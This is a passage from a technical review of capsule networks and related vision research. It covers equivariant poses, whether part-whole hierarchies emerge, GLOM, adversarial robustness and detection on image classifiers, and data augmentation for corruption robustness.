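| CapsIE, capsules | 79.14 | 0.74 | 75.20 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
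| EquiCaps, capsules | 83.24 | 0.78 | 76.91 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

CapsIE is the earlier capsule method from *Capsule Network Projectors are Equivariant and Invariant Learners*. SIE uses a separate network to predict how a rotation changes the representation. AugSelf adds the task of estimating how two views differ. It comes close to EquiCaps on rotation and classifies objects about four points more accurately. When training also included movement, AugSelf predicted movement better than EquiCaps, with an $R^2$ of 0.64 against 0.62.

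These scores are for the features that ResNet-18 learned with the capsules' help, because the predictor did not use the capsule layer. When Konstantinou and colleagues instead used the output of each method's final training layer, EquiCaps reached an $R^2$ of 0.73 for rotation on 3DIEBench and AugSelf reached 0.24. They also multiplied the capsules' pose matrices by a known rotation and searched 50 views of the same object for the closest match. On validation images, the correct view came first 48% of the time for EquiCaps, compared with 36% for CapsIE, 30% for SIE and 2% by chance.

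This is good evidence that capsules can learn poses that change predictably when an object turns, but it does not show that they classify objects better from unfamiliar angles. The dataset samples its views evenly from fixed ranges of angles and, unlike the smallNORB test, the experiment did not withhold part of a range from training.

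## Do trained capsule networks build part-whole hierarchies?

Capsules can learn useful poses when they are trained to, but they are also meant to represent how parts form wholes. The active capsules and the routing weights between them should form a parse tree of each image. In an image of an 8, for example, strokes would join into loops and the loops would join into the digit. A network can classify well without building such a tree, so high accuracy doesn't show that it has built one.

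In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) derived two predictions from the claim that trained capsule networks build part-whole hierarchies. Routing weights should depend on the image, because the same stroke can belong to a 1 in one picture and a 7 in another. A capsule's length should stay the same when the viewpoint changes, because length represents whether an object is present, and turning the object doesn't remove it. They trained 121 architectures with dynamic routing, 81 on MNIST digits (tested on affNIST) and 40 on CIFAR-10, and rejected both predictions.

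### How much routing varies

Take a capsule with $n$ possible targets in the next layer, and let $c_i$ be its routing weight towards target $i$. Mitterreiter and colleagues call routing perfect if the capsule sends everything to a single target on each image and chooses every target equally often. Each weight then equals 1 on a share $1/n$ of the images and 0 on the rest, which gives it a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\tfrac1n(1-\tfrac1n)}$. They divide the actual variation by this ideal:

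$$\mathrm{dyr}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathrm{std}(c_i)}{\sqrt{\tfrac1n(1-\tfrac1n)}},\qquad \mathrm{dys}=n\cdot\mathrm{dyr}.$$

They interpret dys as the expected number of targets. It equals $n$ for perfect routing and 0 for weights that never change, but values in between are not literal counts. For example, a capsule that switches cleanly between two of seven targets scores 2.9 rather than 2.

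The main example has five capsule layers with four routing layers between them. The table shows averages over ten trained copies. A capsule is active on an image if its length exceeds a threshold, and dead if its length stays near zero on all images.

| Capsule layer | Capsules | Alive | Active on an average image | dys towards next layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 16 | 14.9 | 11.2 | 1.72 |
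| 3 | 16 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 16 | 5.9 | 3.5 | 3.78 |
| 5 (digits) | 10 | 10.0 | 3.1 | – |

The scores match the formula only if $n$ excludes dead target capsules. A capsule in layer 2 therefore has about seven possible targets. Its score of 1.72 is well below the 2.9 expected if it switched cleanly between two of them, so when the capsule is active, its target is mostly fixed. All 16 capsules in the first layer were active on every image, which is odd if each represents a part that only some digits have.

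A fixed route can be correct. If a capsule detects only noses, and noses belong only to faces, its routing weights don't need to change between inputs. Nobody knows what the middle capsules represent, so low variation in their routing weights isn't enough to show that routing has failed.

The viewpoint test avoids that problem. Mitterreiter and colleagues recorded each capsule's length on a set of images and again on distorted copies, then compared the two lists, $v^{(1)}$ and $v^{(2)}$:

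$$\frac{v^{(1)}\cdot v^{(2)}}{\|v^{(1)}\|\,\|v^{(2)}\|}.$$

The measure is 1 if no capsule's length changes. It fell in every intermediate layer as rotation, shear, scaling or shifts grew stronger, and a separate test of the original CapsNet design showed a similar decline. A high score is easy to get, because a capsule that is always close to full length scores nearly 1 whatever it represents. The lengths of the primary capsules already changed with viewpoint, so Mitterreiter and colleagues think capsules need different feature-extracting layers beneath them.

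### Why capsules die

Each vote is $\hat u_j=W_ju$, where $u$ is the capsule's output. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_j}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat u_j}\,u^{\top},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u}=\sum_j W_j^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat u_j}.$$

The update to a capsule's outgoing matrices is proportional to its output, and the gradient that reaches the capsule is proportional to those matrices. If the output and the matrices both become very small, neither can recover. Digit capsules don't have this problem because the margin loss acts on them directly, and its gradient doesn't shrink with their length. In the experiments, dead capsules never became active again. In one network with five routing layers, 29 of the 32 capsules in the fourth capsule layer were dead.

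This explains why dead capsules stay dead better than it explains why they die. Normalisation may contribute to their dying, because each part divides its routing weight among the wholes and a whole can therefore receive almost nothing. A transformer's attention gives every output a full share of weight, and Mitterreiter and colleagues argue that this is why transformers avoid the problem.

More layers should allow a richer hierarchy, but the best accuracy at each depth mostly fell as they added layers.

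| Routing layers | affNIST accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 78 |
| 2 | 88 | 79 |
| 3 | 86 | 77 |
| 4 | 85 | 69 |
| 5 | 84 | 49 |
| 6 | 83 | 43 |

They also replaced dynamic routing with fixed, equal weights (uniform routing). On affNIST this helped all 21 of the leading networks they list, and the best rose from 88% to 92%, in line with Gu and Tresp's earlier result. On CIFAR-10, however, dynamic routing did at least as well as uniform routing in all 21 listed networks, and one network with three routing layers fell from 76% to 20% without it. These results contradict their description of uniform routing as better in general.

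The evidence covers only dynamic routing. Mitterreiter and colleagues expect similar problems in other designs that compute routing weights with a softmax, but they didn't test EM routing, self-routing or stacked capsule autoencoders. Most of their networks also have a newer feature extractor than the original CapsNet and at most 128 primary capsules, compared with 1,152 in the original.

### A dataset with known parts

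A direct test needs images whose parts are known in advance. In *SynDaCaTE*, Levi and van der Wilk (2025) generated images from 21 types of lines, characters and words, so they knew the true class and pose of every part and whole. They could therefore study how well a model finds the parts in an image separately from how well it infers the wholes from the parts.

They first trained CapsNet and a small modern convolutional network to classify single objects, using between 100 and 60,000 images. CapsNet was much less accurate when training images were scarce. To find out why, they trained another convolutional network to predict the poses of the parts, then used its internal features in place of the images. With these features as input, both classifiers needed far less data and performed almost equally well.

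CapsNet's bottleneck is therefore finding parts in pixels, which fits with Mitterreiter and colleagues' doubts about the primary capsules. Routing was meant to infer wholes from parts, but CapsNet was no better at this than an ordinary convolutional network.

Levi and van der Wilk then gave several networks the true poses of the parts of one to three objects, in random order, and asked for the class and pose of each object. A set transformer, which applies self-attention to an unordered collection, had less than a tenth the error of any other network tested, but it needed at least two attention layers. Doubling the width, which roughly quadrupled the number of weights, made little difference, so a shortage of weights doesn't explain why a single layer failed. The comparison didn't include CapsNet, so it is unknown how far CapsNet falls short of self-attention.

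### Scaling to larger images

CapsNet uses a separate weight matrix for every pair of primary capsule and class, which becomes impractical on large images. For MNIST, the design needs 1.5 million routing weights. For 224 × 224 ImageNet photographs, the same design would produce about 346,000 primary capsules and, with 1,000 classes, need 44 billion weights in one layer.

Later designs avoided this growth, for example by sharing matrices or using fewer capsules, but their accuracy on ImageNet remained poor. In 2023 Mitterreiter and colleagues cited 60.07% as the best capsule result, achieved by a 2019 network called STAR-Caps, compared with about 90% for the best convolutional networks and transformers. ResNet-50 reaches 76.1%.

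Progress on CIFAR-10 has been better. *MSPCaps* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds a capsule network on top of a ResNet-style convolutional network that produces feature maps at three resolutions. It averages each map over small patches and makes one capsule per patch, 84 in total. Each coarse capsule covers the same area as several finer ones, and its routing weight depends on how closely its vote matches the most similar of their votes. The network computes these weights in a single pass.

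| Network | Weights (millions) | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CapsNet | 6.8 | 74.88 |
| CapsNet, seven-network ensemble | 6.8 (as listed) | 89.40 |
| DeepCaps | 13.5 | 91.01 |
| OrthCaps-D | 0.57 | 90.56 |
| MSPCaps, small | 0.34 | 88.71 |
| MSPCaps, large | 10.9 | 92.88 |

A variant of the large network with smaller patches reached 93.30%. The new routing contributed little to these figures. When Hu and colleagues replaced it with dynamic routing, accuracy fell to 92.56% for the large network and 87.46% for the small one. In Hahn and colleagues' earlier comparison, ResNet-20 reached 92.06% without capsules. MSPCaps therefore brings capsules roughly level with a modest convolutional network on small photographs. Hu and colleagues didn't test it on ImageNet.

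### GLOM: agreement without routing

Hinton proposed GLOM in 2021 as an idea about representation and said it was not a working system. It gives each location in the image a column of about five vectors, one for each level of the hierarchy. At a point on a nose, these might describe a nostril, a nose, a face and a person. All locations on the same face should converge to the same face-level vector, forming what Hinton calls an island. Small islands for parts sit inside larger islands for wholes, and this nesting represents the parse tree.

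At every step, each vector becomes a weighted average of its previous value, a prediction from the level below, a prediction from the level above, and an attention-weighted average of the vectors at the same level in nearby columns. For the attention average, location $x$ gives location $y$ a weight proportional to $\exp(\beta\,L_x\cdot L_y)$, where $L_x$ is the vector at $x$ and $\beta$ controls how selective the attention is. The weights are scaled to add up to 1 for each $x$. Suppose $\beta=1$ and a location with the vector (2, 0) attends to itself, to a neighbour with (1.8, 0.6) and to another with (0, 2). The weights are 0.59, 0.40 and 0.01, and the average is (1.90, 0.26). This average pulls the location's vector towards the similar neighbour, while the dissimilar one has almost no effect.

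Every column uses the same networks to make predictions between levels. The downward network also receives the location, so the same face vector can produce a nose vector in one place and a mouth vector in another.

In GLOM, each location builds its own vector for the whole, so parts don't have to be assigned to ready-made capsules. A part's prediction about the whole can also start out vague and become more precise as other parts contribute, whereas in EM routing the prediction is fixed, even for an ellipse that might be either eye.

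GLOM's drawback is that it has no explicit pose matrices, so agreement is no longer preserved automatically when the viewpoint changes. Hinton argues that the shared networks will learn to handle new views because they will be trained on so many kinds of object from so many angles. This is a prediction about training, whereas the original argument for capsules was algebraic.

### Small tests of GLOM

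*Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts* (Culp, Sabour and Hinton, 2022) tested a two-level version of GLOM on objects made of five ellipses, such as a face or a sheep. The network received a list of numbers for each ellipse instead of pixels. A single ellipse gives little information about which object it belongs to, so the network had to find an interpretation consistent with several ellipses.

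Culp and colleagues' network separated two overlapping objects, but only with attention switched on. On images with one of 20 random shapes, its mean squared error for the object's pose was 0.000026, compared with 0.010 for an autoencoder with more than twice as many weights. When they distorted one or two ellipses, the network largely corrected them. They also trained it on two separate 90-degree ranges of rotation and tested it on the ranges between. Its error grew with distance from the training angles, but it could still classify objects to some extent. The autoencoder failed to classify them.

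This shows that the mechanism can work when the parts are given and training supplies the correct answers. The autoencoder was a weak baseline because it had to learn separately about each position in the input list, although Culp and colleagues made this easier by keeping the parts in a fixed order. They acknowledge that a transformer would have been a better comparison, and the later SynDaCaTE results suggest that it would have performed well.

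*Interpretable part-whole hierarchies and conceptual-semantic relationships in neural networks* (Garau, Bisagno and colleagues, 2022) introduces Agglomerator, a GLOM-style classifier for real images. A convolutional network turns the image into patches, and the columns then exchange information over several steps. Training first pulls together the representations of images from the same class, then fits a classifier on top. Garau and colleagues report that Agglomerator matches or outperforms existing methods on several small datasets, including smallNORB and CIFAR-100. They present the islands as a way to interpret the network, not as a measure of whether its parse trees are correct.

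*Asynchronous Perception Machine for Test Time Training* (Modi and Rawat, 2024) describes a narrower test. The network compresses an image into one vector, combines it with a location and predicts the features there. It trains afresh on each test image by matching its average prediction to a single vector from CLIP, a large model trained on captioned images. At the highest severity of ImageNet-C, its average accuracy was 50.3%, against 42.1% for CLIP alone. If the network copied CLIP's vector exactly and used the same class descriptions, it would give the same answers as CLIP, so something other than exact copying must account for the gain. The experiment supports the idea that a network can produce features for any location it is given, but it doesn't test whether the network builds a part-whole hierarchy.

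### The 2026 proposal

Modi and Rawat (2026), in *Modern GLOM Canonical Locks that encode part-whole hierarchies*, concede that their earlier network's internal representations collapsed when they trained it for ordinary classification, and that attempts to label individual regions of an image failed completely. They also say they were wrong to assume that a transformer's layers naturally encode part-whole hierarchies.

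Their new proposal represents the relation between a part and a whole as a fixed angle between two vectors, which they call a canonical lock. Both vectors can rotate as long as the angle stays the same. They argue that the two levels would be indistinguishable if the part and whole vectors pointed in the same direction. An upward network predicts a whole from each part, and a downward network learns to recover the part from the whole. Because every part predicts its own whole, the design needs no routing, and similar predictions can be grouped afterwards.

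The measurements are much more limited. In toy runs with one whole vector and three part vectors, the parts became perpendicular to the whole after about 30 steps from one starting arrangement and about 60 from another. Modi and Rawat drew a line through these two points, used it to predict 22.5 steps for a third arrangement, and reported a match. However, in that run the parts became perpendicular to the whole again at about 40 and 60 steps. Modi and Rawat also raise the objection that random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. They reply that a network could learn any angle, but the toy runs don't demonstrate this for any angle other than 90 degrees.

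One example shows a face parsed at five levels, from 11 classes such as nose and upper lip down to just face and background. From finest to coarsest, accuracy on this image was 91.9%, 90.0%, 91.6%, 96.9% and 98.2%. Separate classifiers learned each level from labels, so the labels supplied the hierarchy, and it did not have to emerge from agreement between vectors.

The second level only merges classes from the first, so a pixel labelled correctly at the first level should also be labelled correctly at the second. Yet accuracy drops from 91.9% to 90.0%. If these figures are shares of pixels, the labels at the two levels are inconsistent on at least 1.9% of the image. Modi and Rawat also say that the network can learn from a single training image and generalise to a whole test set with competitive accuracy, but they leave the numbers for a later paper.

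## Do capsule networks resist adversarial attack?

Capsule networks' early reputation for resisting adversarial attack is based mostly on tests against weak attacks. In 2021 an attack designed for capsules removed most of their apparent advantage. Researchers have also used capsules to detect adversarial images, with some success against attackers who know about the detector.

### The 2018 claim

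Hinton and colleagues attacked their EM-routing capsule network and a convolutional network on the smallNORB photographs of toys. Random guessing among the five classes gives 20% accuracy. FGSM pushed the convolutional network's accuracy well below 20% with an $\varepsilon$ of only 0.2, while the capsule network's never fell below 20%. The capsule network also did much better against the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes several smaller FGSM steps.

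A network can appear robust because numerical problems make its gradient unusable, so Hinton and colleagues checked the capsule network's gradient. It contained fewer zeros than the convolutional network's. Its values were about 100 times smaller, whereas in an earlier defence with a known numerical fault they were smaller by a factor of $10^{16}$. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a hundredfold reduction doesn't hinder it. The check makes a vanished gradient unlikely, but it doesn't establish that the gradient points towards the most harmful change.

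In a black-box test, the researchers made adversarial examples with one convolutional network, then tried them on the capsule network and a second convolutional network. The capsule network did not do noticeably better than the second convolutional network, which gives reason to doubt that it resists attacks in general. Its advantage appeared only when the attack followed its own gradient, as one would expect if that gradient were a poor guide to finding adversarial examples.

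### Four attacks on matched networks

*On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Michels, Uelwer and colleagues, 2019) compared capsule networks using dynamic routing with convolutional networks that had nearly equal accuracy on unaltered images. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

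The experiments used four attacks without a size limit and measured how large a perturbation each needed. The Carlini–Wagner attack aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class. DeepFool, which treats the network as locally linear, accepted any wrong class. The boundary attack used only the network's predictions, not its gradients. The universal attack added the same perturbation to many images until accuracy fell below 50%. The table gives the average $L_2$ size of the perturbations, with the convolutional network first and the capsule network second. A larger number means the attack had to change the image more.

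| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner | Boundary | DeepFool | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.40 / 1.82 | 3.07 / 3.26 | 1.07 / 2.02 | 6.71 / 11.45 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.51 / 0.50 | 1.24 / 0.93 | 0.31 / 0.55 | 2.61 / 5.31 |
| SVHN | 0.67 / 0.60 | 2.42 / 1.88 | 0.41 / 0.80 | 2.46 / 8.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.37 / 0.23 | 1.38 / 0.72 | 0.23 / 0.16 | 2.45 / 2.70 |

Michels and colleagues concluded that capsule networks are not more robust in general. Capsule networks did better under all four attacks on MNIST but worse under three of the four on CIFAR-10. On the other two datasets, the ranking depended on the attack.

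Their figures favour capsules slightly more than that suggests. An attacker would choose whichever attack needs the smallest change, and by that standard capsules lead on every dataset except CIFAR-10. However, on those other three datasets, the smallest change for capsules came from a Carlini–Wagner attack that had to produce a particular wrong class. This is harder than producing any wrong class, so a version that accepted any of them would probably have needed a smaller change.

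### Attacking the votes

In *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) suspected that routing was masking the gradient. An attack on the final output has to follow the gradient back through every routing round. Their attack skips routing when it searches for a perturbation. It takes a plain average of the votes for each class and alters the image to make that average favour a wrong class. The complete network, including routing, then classifies the altered image.

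The table compares the accuracy, in per cent, of a ResNet-18 with capsules as its final layers and an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The PGD attacks have an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.031. Some of the networks were adversarially trained.

| Network | Clean | PGD on the output | PGD on the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92.18 | 0 | – |
| Capsules | 92.80 | 17.30 | 4.83 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 79.45 | 43.91 | – |
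| Capsules, adversarial training | 75.00 | 45.49 | 43.65 |
| Capsules, adversarial training on both attacks | 76.42 | 49.62 | 44.12 |

Without adversarial training, the capsule network lost almost three quarters of its apparent robustness under the vote attack. On SVHN, at a perturbation limit of 0.047, its accuracy fell from 34.82% under the ordinary attack to 8.11% under the vote attack. The vote attack was also more effective than the ordinary one when combined with FGSM, BIM, DeepFool or Carlini–Wagner.

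Gu and colleagues found that after an ordinary attack, most votes for the correct class were nearly perpendicular to that class's output capsule, so they had little effect on it. The vote attack made more of these votes count against the correct class and strengthened the votes for the strongest competing class.

The capsule network still had an accuracy of 4.83%, compared with zero for the ordinary network, but that is too low to offer practical protection. Gu and colleagues declined to call it more robust, partly because its transformation matrices give it more weights and partly because a better attack might eliminate its remaining accuracy.

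Adversarial training gives a more useful comparison because both networks are then substantially robust. In this comparison, capsules brought no measurable gain. On CIFAR-10, both networks had about 44% accuracy under attack, but the capsule network had lower clean accuracy. On SVHN, the capsule network had 30.44% accuracy under the vote attack, against 36.05% for the ResNet. Adding the vote attack to its training raised the capsule network's accuracy to 34.92%. Training on the vote attack alone was ineffective because the network's routing could adapt to the perturbations.

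### Tests of DeepCaps

*RobCaps*, Marchisio and colleagues' comparison of networks on distorted images, also tests DeepCaps against adversarial attacks. The table gives percentage accuracy under PGD.

| Dataset | $\varepsilon$ | DeepCaps | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.05 | 1.20 | 86.78 |
| Traffic signs | 0.02 | 50.35 | 18.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 37.49 | 1.41 |

DeepCaps was far ahead on photographs and far behind on digits. Marchisio and colleagues think this is because capsules generalise better on more complex images. But Michels and colleagues found capsules strongest on MNIST's digits and weakest on CIFAR-10's photographs, so complexity doesn't explain both sets of results. The perturbation limit for CIFAR-10 is also only about a sixth of the usual 8/255.

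One result does support a real advantage on photographs. Marchisio and colleagues made adversarial examples for each network and tried them on the other. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, DeepCaps withstood ResNet-20's examples better than ResNet-20 withstood those of DeepCaps. Masking in DeepCaps can't weaken examples made with another network's gradient. (An earlier comparison on traffic signs, by Marchisio, Nanfa and colleagues (2019), in *CapsAttacks*, rests on two example images.)

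They also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on 500 images, but for at most ten iterations on MNIST and five on CIFAR-10. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2020) allowed up to 1,000 for the same attack. The table shows the average $L_2$ size of the perturbations and the percentage of images on which the attack succeeded.

| Network | MNIST size | MNIST success | CIFAR-10 size | CIFAR-10 success |
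|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.94 | 100 | 0.12 | 100 |
| Convolutional, same depth as DeepCaps | 0.95 | 100 | 0.23 | 100 |
| DeepCaps, dynamic routing | 1.24 | 86.8 | 0.34 | 100 |
| DeepCaps, no iterative routing | 1.62 | 74.0 | 0.46 | 100 |
| DeepCaps, self-routing | 2.28 | 48.6 | 0.52 | 99.2 |

Even this very short attack fooled DeepCaps with dynamic routing on every CIFAR-10 image tried, which shows that the network is vulnerable on that dataset. The attack's failures on MNIST are inconclusive, since a longer attack might have succeeded.

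The perturbation sizes are also hard to interpret, because five steps give the Carlini–Wagner attack little time to shrink its perturbation. A larger perturbation may mean that the nearest misclassified input is further away, or only that the search is slower. Marchisio and colleagues assume that a more robust network needs more iterations, but a network with a misleading gradient also needs more. When Michels and colleagues used this attack on CIFAR-10, it fooled the capsule network with a smaller perturbation than it needed for the comparison network.

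Marchisio and colleagues conclude that dynamic routing contributes little to robustness. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, DeepCaps did better without iterative routing on all three datasets. Under PGD, routing helped slightly on MNIST. The paper is inconsistent about CIFAR-10, reporting that accuracy fell faster without routing but then concluding that routing doesn't help on complex images.

These results fit poorly with the idea that routing masks the gradient, since removing routing should then make the network easier to attack. But the attack was too short to be conclusive, and Gu and colleagues tested a different capsule network.

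Adversarial training with PGD at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.03 made DeepCaps more accurate under PGD attack on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. Against the short Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the average perturbation grew from 0.34 to 0.84 and the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 96.6%. Marchisio and colleagues compared the adversarially trained DeepCaps only with an ordinarily trained one, so the gain is evidence for adversarial training, not for capsules.

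### Evaluations since 2025

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a capsule network with AutoAttack. Such a test would be informative because one of AutoAttack's four components uses no gradients, so it would not be affected if routing distorted them.

In the most recent test, Hu and colleagues attacked their 2025 network, MSPCaps, with FGSM and ten steps of BIM on CIFAR-10. The large version's accuracy stayed high as $\varepsilon$ grew, but the small version's fell below that of the original CapsNet once $\varepsilon$ exceeded 0.01. They did not compare these networks with a convolutional network.

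*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* cites a 2019 checklist for such tests. The checklist includes adapting attacks to the defence, using a variety of attacks, and checking that each attack has converged. Hu and colleagues used two closely related attacks and adapted neither to their routing method. A network without adversarial training whose results barely change with a larger $\varepsilon$ also shows a common symptom of gradient masking. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that robustness figures are particularly sensitive to the attack's configuration.

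*Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025) still calls capsules' robustness to adversarial attack "inherent", citing three papers from 2021 and 2023.

### Detecting attacks by reconstruction

CapsNet's decoder redraws the input image from the capsule of the correct class during training. In *DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018), the decoder also serves as a detector. Suppose an attacker makes CapsNet read a 4 as a 9. The decoder then redraws the image from the "9" capsule, and the result usually differs from the 4 in the input. With $f(x)$ for the predicted class, $v_{f(x)}$ for its capsule and $r$ for the decoder, the network rejects the image if

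$$\|r(v_{f(x)})-x\|_2>\theta .$$

Frosst and colleagues set the threshold $\theta$ so that the detector wrongly rejects 5% of clean images. They didn't tune $\theta$ to any particular attack.

The detection method doesn't require capsules. It can also use a convolutional network whose last hidden layer has a separate group of neurons for each class, redrawing the image from the predicted class's group. A simpler version redraws the image from the whole layer. The capsule network and these two convolutional networks had the same number of weights and similar accuracy on clean images. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the method detected adversarial images to some degree with all three networks, but on SVHN it detected white-box BIM attacks only with the capsule network.

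Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, measured the undetected rate, the share of attacks that fool the classifier and pass the detector. On MNIST, targeted PGD fooled CapsNet on 86% of images, but the detector flagged all of these. The untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack was harder to detect, with undetected rates of 19% for CapsNet, 28% for the convolutional network with class groups and 63% for the simpler convolutional network.

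The detector also caught mistakes on digits with common corruptions. After a change in contrast, CapsNet misread 92% of the digits, while the two convolutional networks misread 72% to 73%. CapsNet's detector flagged all of its mistakes, but the convolutional networks made undetected mistakes on 33% and 49% of the images.

### Attackers who know about the detector

None of these attacks was designed to avoid detection, so Qin and colleagues developed one that alternates between the aims of making the network choose the wrong class and keeping the reconstruction error small. In the table, the first number is the percentage of targeted attacks that fooled the classifier, and the second is the percentage that also escaped detection.

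| Dataset | CapsNet | Convolutional, class groups | Convolutional, whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50.7 / 33.7 | 98.6 / 68.1 | 95.5 / 71.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.7 / 29.8 | 89.8 / 84.4 | 94.6 / 88.4 |
| SVHN | 82.0 / 79.2 | 99.0 / 97.9 | 99.5 / 99.3 |

CapsNet did best on all three datasets, but its detector caught very few of the successful attacks on SVHN. On that dataset, 97.5% of untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong class, escaped detection.

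Many of the images from successful attacks were no longer adversarial in the usual sense, because they had come to resemble the target class. In randomly chosen SVHN examples with a perturbation limit of 25/255, several of the house numbers that CapsNet misread as 0 actually looked like a 0. This rarely happened with the convolutional networks. Attacks on CapsNet also succeeded more often between similar classes, such as a shirt and a T-shirt, than between dissimilar ones. Qin and colleagues take this as a sign that CapsNet relies on features more like the ones people use. The undetected rate also overstates the detector's failures, because it counts images that really look like a 0 and were rightly accepted as one.

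Gu and colleagues then combined their vote attack with the detector-aware one. On Fashion-MNIST, with any wrong class allowed, this raised CapsNet's undetected rate under PGD from 78.2% to 86.1%. The convolutional network with class groups had a rate of 81.2%, so CapsNet no longer had an advantage over it. The vote attack's perturbations were about the same size as the ordinary attack's, and the images looked much the same.

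In a 2020 follow-up, Qin and colleagues added two more checks. The winning capsule's reconstruction must be closer to the input than any other capsule's, and the network must give that reconstruction the same label as the input. An extra training loss encourages the two labels to match. The system rejects an image that fails any of the three checks.

On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 and a detector that wrongly rejected 5% of clean images, 28.9% of detector-aware attacks fooled the capsule classifier and escaped detection. For two earlier detectors that didn't use capsules, the figure was about 98%. But attacks on those earlier systems nearly always fooled the classifier, while attacks on the capsule network did so only 46.8% of the time. Much of the improvement therefore came from attacks that failed to change the label as intended, and about 62% of the attacks that did fool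 the capsule classifier also escaped detection. Qin and colleagues checked that longer attacks had little more success and that attacks above 50/255 always succeeded. They did not use an attack aimed at the capsules' votes. That attack appeared a year later and might have fooled the classifier more often.

People also labeled SVHN images altered by up to 16/255. They saw the target digit in 69.7% of black-box attacks that had fooled the capsule network and escaped detection, versus 14.3% for a comparable convolutional network without a detector. White-box attacks on the capsule network produced fewer images that resembled the target. On CIFAR-10, the altered images did not reliably look like the target class, though they were much harder to identify than clean ones.

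Reconstruction error is also harder to interpret for larger photographs. Two images with similar content can differ greatly pixel by pixel, so a large error isn't necessarily a sign of an attack. Backgrounds add to the problem, because a capsule that represents a dog doesn't need to store the details of the room behind it. The 2020 network has extra capsules for the background, but Qin and colleagues tested it only on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

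## How does data augmentation work, and how much does it help on corrupted images?

Data augmentation leaves the architecture alone and changes the training images. In ordinary training, a network adjusts its weights to minimise $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[L(p(x),y)]$, where $p(x)$ is its predicted class probabilities for image $x$ and $L$ is the loss. With augmentation, the training program first alters each image with a transformation $t$, chosen at random from a set $T$, and usually keeps the label:

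$$\min\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[L(p(t(x)),y)\big].$$

The network receives a different version of the same photograph on each pass through the data, so it can't rely on details that the alterations destroy. (Adversarial training has a similar form, but it looks for the most harmful alteration instead of picking one at random.)

Like ordinary training, this objective doesn't directly reward consistent answers. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 95% on a photograph and 60% on a rotated copy. Both answers are right, and the loss pushes each probability towards 100% separately. A second approach also penalises the difference between the predictions:

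$$L(p(x),y)+\lambda\,D\big(p(x),\,p(t_1(x)),\,p(t_2(x))\big).$$

Here $D$ is zero when all the predictions agree, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The label loss is necessary because a network could make $D$ zero by giving every image the same prediction.

### Ways to alter an image

Random flips and crops have long been standard. TrivialAugment, from 2021, adds stronger operations. For each image, it randomly picks one of 14 operations and one of 31 strengths. Five operations are geometric: rotation, plus horizontal and vertical shear and translation. Most of the others change brightness, contrast, sharpness or colour, or reduce the number of brightness levels. An earlier method, AutoAugment, used a compute-intensive search to find good combinations of similar operations. TrivialAugment does at least as well without a search.

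Other methods hide part of the image (Random Erasing) or add random noise. Noise over the whole image tends to lower accuracy on clean images, so Patch Gaussian adds it only inside a randomly placed square. In their study of label smoothing, Siedel and colleagues trained the same network with each method. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with results for corrupted images averaged over 19 corruptions.

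| Training images | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips only | 93.9 | 73.0 | 73.9 | 45.5 |
| Random Erasing | 94.9 | 74.2 | 75.7 | 47.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 91.7 | 83.3 | 68.9 | 57.2 |
| Patch Gaussian | 94.3 | 81.4 | 73.7 | 55.3 |
| TrivialAugment | 96.4 | 86.8 | 80.4 | 64.0 |
| TrivialAugment and Patch Gaussian | 96.3 | 91.0 | 79.6 | 68.8 |

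These gains are partly due to overlap between the augmentations and the test corruptions. The 19 corruptions include Gaussian noise, as well as the brightness and contrast changes that TrivialAugment uses.

Mixup blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x=m\,x_i+(1-m)\,x_j,\qquad \tilde y=m\,y_i+(1-m)\,y_j .$$

With $m=0.7$, a pixel with a brightness of 200 in a photograph of a dog and 100 in one of a cat becomes $0.7\times200+0.3\times100=170$, and the label becomes 70% dog and 30% cat. The cross-entropy loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the network predicts those proportions. A more confident prediction of 90% dog and 10% cat gives a loss of 0.76. Mixup thus trains the network to change its answer gradually between one image and another. CutMix, a related method, pastes a rectangle from one image into the other and weights the two labels by the area each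 image covers.

Style transfer repaints a photograph with the textures and colours of another picture, such as a painting. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, use a common version that works on feature maps. An encoder network turns the photograph into maps $c$ and the painting into maps $s$, and each map of the photograph takes on the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the painting's:

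$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(c,s)=\sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)}+\mu(s).$$

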